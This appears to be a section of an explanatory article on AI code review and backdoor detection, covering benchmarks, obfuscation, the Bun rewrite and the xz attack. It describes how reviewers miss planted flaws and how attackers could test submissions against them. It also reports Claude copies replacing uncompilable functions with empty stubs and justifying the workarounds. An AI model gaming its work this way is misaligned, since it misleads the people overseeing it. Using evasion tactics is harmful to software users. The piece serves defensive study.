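In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025), Amro and Alalfi gave GitHub's AI reviewer code with known vulnerabilities. It often missed serious ones, such as flaws that let an attacker insert database commands, and commented mainly on style and typos.

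### Backdoors in compiled programs

Compiling a program removes most of the names and structure that make source code readable. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, tested whether AI agents could find backdoors in compiled programs. They added backdoors by hand to four open-source network programs: a web server, a load balancer, a login server and dnsmasq, which assigns network addresses. The agents received the compiled files and standard analysis tools, and in most tasks had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor.

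The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 49% of the tasks. Across the models, 28% of the tests on clean programs produced a false alarm. In one false alarm, Gemini 3 Pro reported that a server executed a command-line option's value as a command, but the source code only reads that value as a number.

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's results page, lists 33 tasks and 26 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found 49% of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest effort setting, found 46% and raised no false alarms. The 33 tasks include only a few clean programs, because they also cover planted backdoors and tests of tool use. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing about 300,000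 clean programs without a false alarm.

False alarms add up quickly here too. Suppose one program in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a company scans 100,000 programs with a model that finds 49% of backdoors and flags 17% of clean programs. The model would find 49 of the 100 backdoors and wrongly flag almost 17,000 clean programs.

Finding the relevant code is not always enough to catch hidden behavior. Grabowski and colleagues added seven lines to dnsmasq that run the contents of an undocumented field in a network message as a command. Opus 4.6 found the function and saw that it ran a command, but concluded that this was probably dnsmasq's normal feature for running scripts and moved on without checking where the command came from.

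A tool that runs the program can avoid this kind of misjudgment. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) present one such tool, Lily, which spends ten minutes feeding automatically generated inputs to a new version of a program. For each input, it records which services the program requests from the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. Lily raises an alarm if an input leads to a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not produce on the same input.

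| Lily's test | Backdoored | Safe | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single changes | 13 | 432 | 90% | 0.2% |
| Whole releases | 50 | 50 | 83% | 4.3% |

At these rates, a project that accepts 1,000 changes a month would see about two false alarms a month, which a maintainer could easily check. But Lily can report only behavior that it has observed, so one of its inputs has to set off the backdoor. Finding such an input was feasible for a real backdoor in the file server vsFTPd, which gave full control of the machine to anyone who logged in with the username ":)". Lily could not feasibly guess a random 128-bit trigger that the program stores only as a hash.

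### Undoing obfuscation

The tools people use to obfuscate software today are much weaker than indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). One of the strongest techniques is virtualization. The obfuscator creates a new set of machine instructions, translates the program into them, and adds an interpreter that runs them. An analyst has to work out what each new instruction does before recovering the original program.

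Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASIF*, tested language models on this task with three commercial obfuscators:

| Obfuscator | Best model | Instructions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Code Virtualizer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 104 of 138 (75%) |
| Themida | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 of 138 (41%) |
| VMProtect | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 183 of 237 (77%) |

One unknown instruction can obscure a whole calculation, so a model that recovers three quarters of the instructions may recover less than three quarters of the program. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the models could reconstruct complete programs.

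Recognizing virtualization is much easier than undoing it. *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026) presents a model that identifies the main parts of the interpreter with 99.8% accuracy.

Models have had partial success undoing simpler obfuscation. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) obfuscates small C and C++ programs with up to six transformations, such as adding branches that never run or hiding the order of the steps. At the heaviest level, DeepSeek-R1's output scored 63% for preserving the original's meaning. A reviewer needs more than this similarity score, because a program with a trigger is also very similar to one without. On 36,260 obfuscated JavaScript programs, *JsDeObsBench* (2025) finds that language models simplify the code more than earlier tools do.

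In *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (2025), some transformations defeated all eight models tested. But the paper notes that the security company Quarkslab had already undone the obfuscator's protections with specialized software and a lot of manual work, so a model's failure is weak evidence that a transformation is hard to reverse. All of these experiments also used models that are no longer the best available.

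None of this is evidence about iO, which has a security proof. Commercial obfuscators have no such proof, and they protect a program only while analysts find the transformations too laborious to undo. Their advantage over iO is that the obfuscated program still runs at a usable speed.

If the payment program compares the reference field with k and its author runs it through a commercial obfuscator, an analyst who reverses the obfuscation recovers k. If the author stored f(k) instead, the analyst recovers only f(k), and the one-way function f still protects the trigger.

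### A million lines in eleven days

Even readable code is a problem if there is too much of it. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs outside a browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. One engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, and the work took 11 days. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.)

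The final change added 1,009,272 lines. A person would have had to read more than one line per second, without sleeping, to get through them all in 11 days. The new version was soon in wide use. Willison (2026) searched an installed copy of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and found the names of 563 of the new version's Rust source files.

Sumner describes several checks, most of them before he merged the code and some afterwards:

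| Check | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The Rust compiler | Many memory errors, whatever the input | Wrong logic, and memory errors in the 4% of code marked "unsafe" |
| The existing test suite, with over a million assertions | Wrong behavior on the tested inputs | A trigger that no test contains |
| Two Claude reviewers for each change | Errors that Claude can recognize from the change itself | Errors that Claude tends to overlook |
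| Sumner's own reading of part of the code | Errors in the parts he read | Errors in the rest |
| Automated testing of Bun's parsers after the merge, with 100 billion runs so far | Crashes on inputs that the tester can reach | Wrong results that do not cause a crash |

He also reports 11 rounds of AI security review since the merge.

Only the compiler's check covers every input. Like the Linux kernel's verifier, it does this by restricting what programmers can write. It also lets reviewers concentrate on the roughly 27,000 lines in blocks marked "unsafe", which one person could read in a few weeks.

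The reviewers were separate copies of Claude that saw the change but not the author's reasoning, so the author's justification couldn't influence them. But separate copies can still miss the same bugs. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 missed mostly the same bugs in the middle row of their table. GPT-6-Sol, from another company, caught 69% of the bugs that Sonnet 5 missed, and all three models missed only 28 of the 1,088 bugs. A reviewer from a different company would probably have added more to the Bun checks than another copy of Claude.

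Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, that got through the checks before the merge. In one, a line updates a list inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig runs the line in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent leaves it out of the version that users receive. The two lines look almost the same, and the developers' version worked correctly.

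Nineteen accidental departures from the original passed the checks, so a deliberate one could have passed them too, though there is no sign that anyone planted anything in Bun. Sumner had a complete and trusted reference program, which is what a reviewer would normally want most, but he had no practical way to prove that the two versions were equivalent.

### Rejecting code that nobody can understand

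Unlike malware analysts, reviewers of a submission can refuse code they can't understand. Sumner used a version of this rule when some copies of Claude were substituting empty functions for ones that would not compile, and writing long comments to explain their workarounds. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and reports that the problem stopped within a few hours.

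The rule defeats the iO method of planting a trigger, because the obfuscated program is unreadable and enormous. It also makes unexplained constants suspect, because a random-looking 256-bit number could be the stored value that a trigger is checked against. Legitimate programs contain such numbers too, but programmers can often show where the numbers come from. The constants in SHA-256, for example, come from the square and cube roots of small prime numbers, so anyone can recompute them. A public key has no such derivation, so the reviewer has to confirm it with its owner.

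Some files are unreadable even when nothing is hidden in them. A reviewer can check compiled programs and generated tables by running the compiler or generator again and comparing the results, if the process gives the same output each time. This doesn't work well for the weights of a large neural network, because training is expensive and hard to repeat exactly. Even an exact repeat isn't always enough, because a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in the random numbers that training starts from.

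The 2024 attack on xz Utils, a widely used set of compression tools, exploited unreadable files of this kind. Yang and colleagues recount that the attacker spent years making honest contributions, then hid an encoded backdoor in the project's test files. Test files for a compression tool are often unreadable, so nobody had a reason to object. A build script that appeared only in the official release packages activated the backdoor. An engineer discovered it by chance while investigating slow logins.

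The rule also doesn't help against a planted flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, because a reviewer can understand what every line is for and still not notice that one of them is wrong. The bugs in Yang and colleagues' experiment were in readable code, and so was Bun's faulty assertion.

It also depends on reviewers knowing when they don't understand something. Opus 4.6 had a plausible explanation for the command in dnsmasq, so a rule against code it couldn't explain would not have stopped it. A stricter rule might have worked, such as requiring the reviewer to trace every command to its source before approving the program.

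### What detection rates say about a better author

A reviewer's detection rate depends on who planted the bugs. In the histories of 50 to 199 changes, Sonnet 5 missed 37% of the bugs that the model GLM 5.3 planted with Claude Code, compared with 14% to 28% of those planted by the other models. Grabowski and colleagues say that their backdoors "weren't particularly sophisticated" and that a skilled analyst could find them fairly easily, so the 49% detection rate is for relatively easy cases.

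In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the bug writers also did not see the reviewers' instructions and could not revise a bug after a reviewer caught it. A real attacker may be able to buy access to the same reviewer and test submissions in private. Suppose the reviewer misses 15% of an attacker's bugs and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is then 1 − 0.85^20, or about 96%. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure is only illustrative, but an 85% catch rate would give little protection against an attacker who can test submissions beforehand.

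A stronger author can submit the same kind of flaw that a weaker author got past a reviewer, so the measured miss rate is a rough minimum for stronger authors who are trying to get flaws through. A catch shows only that the reviewer can find that particular flaw. Like the experiments on backdoored language models, these experiments don't test the cryptographic results.

A high catch rate can still deter an author who has a lot to lose. If a reviewer finds a line that compares an input with a secret value, the author will probably lose the project's trust, which can take years to earn, as it did for the xz attacker. An author whose planted flaw looks like a mistake loses only that submission and can try again after the reviewer fixes the bug.
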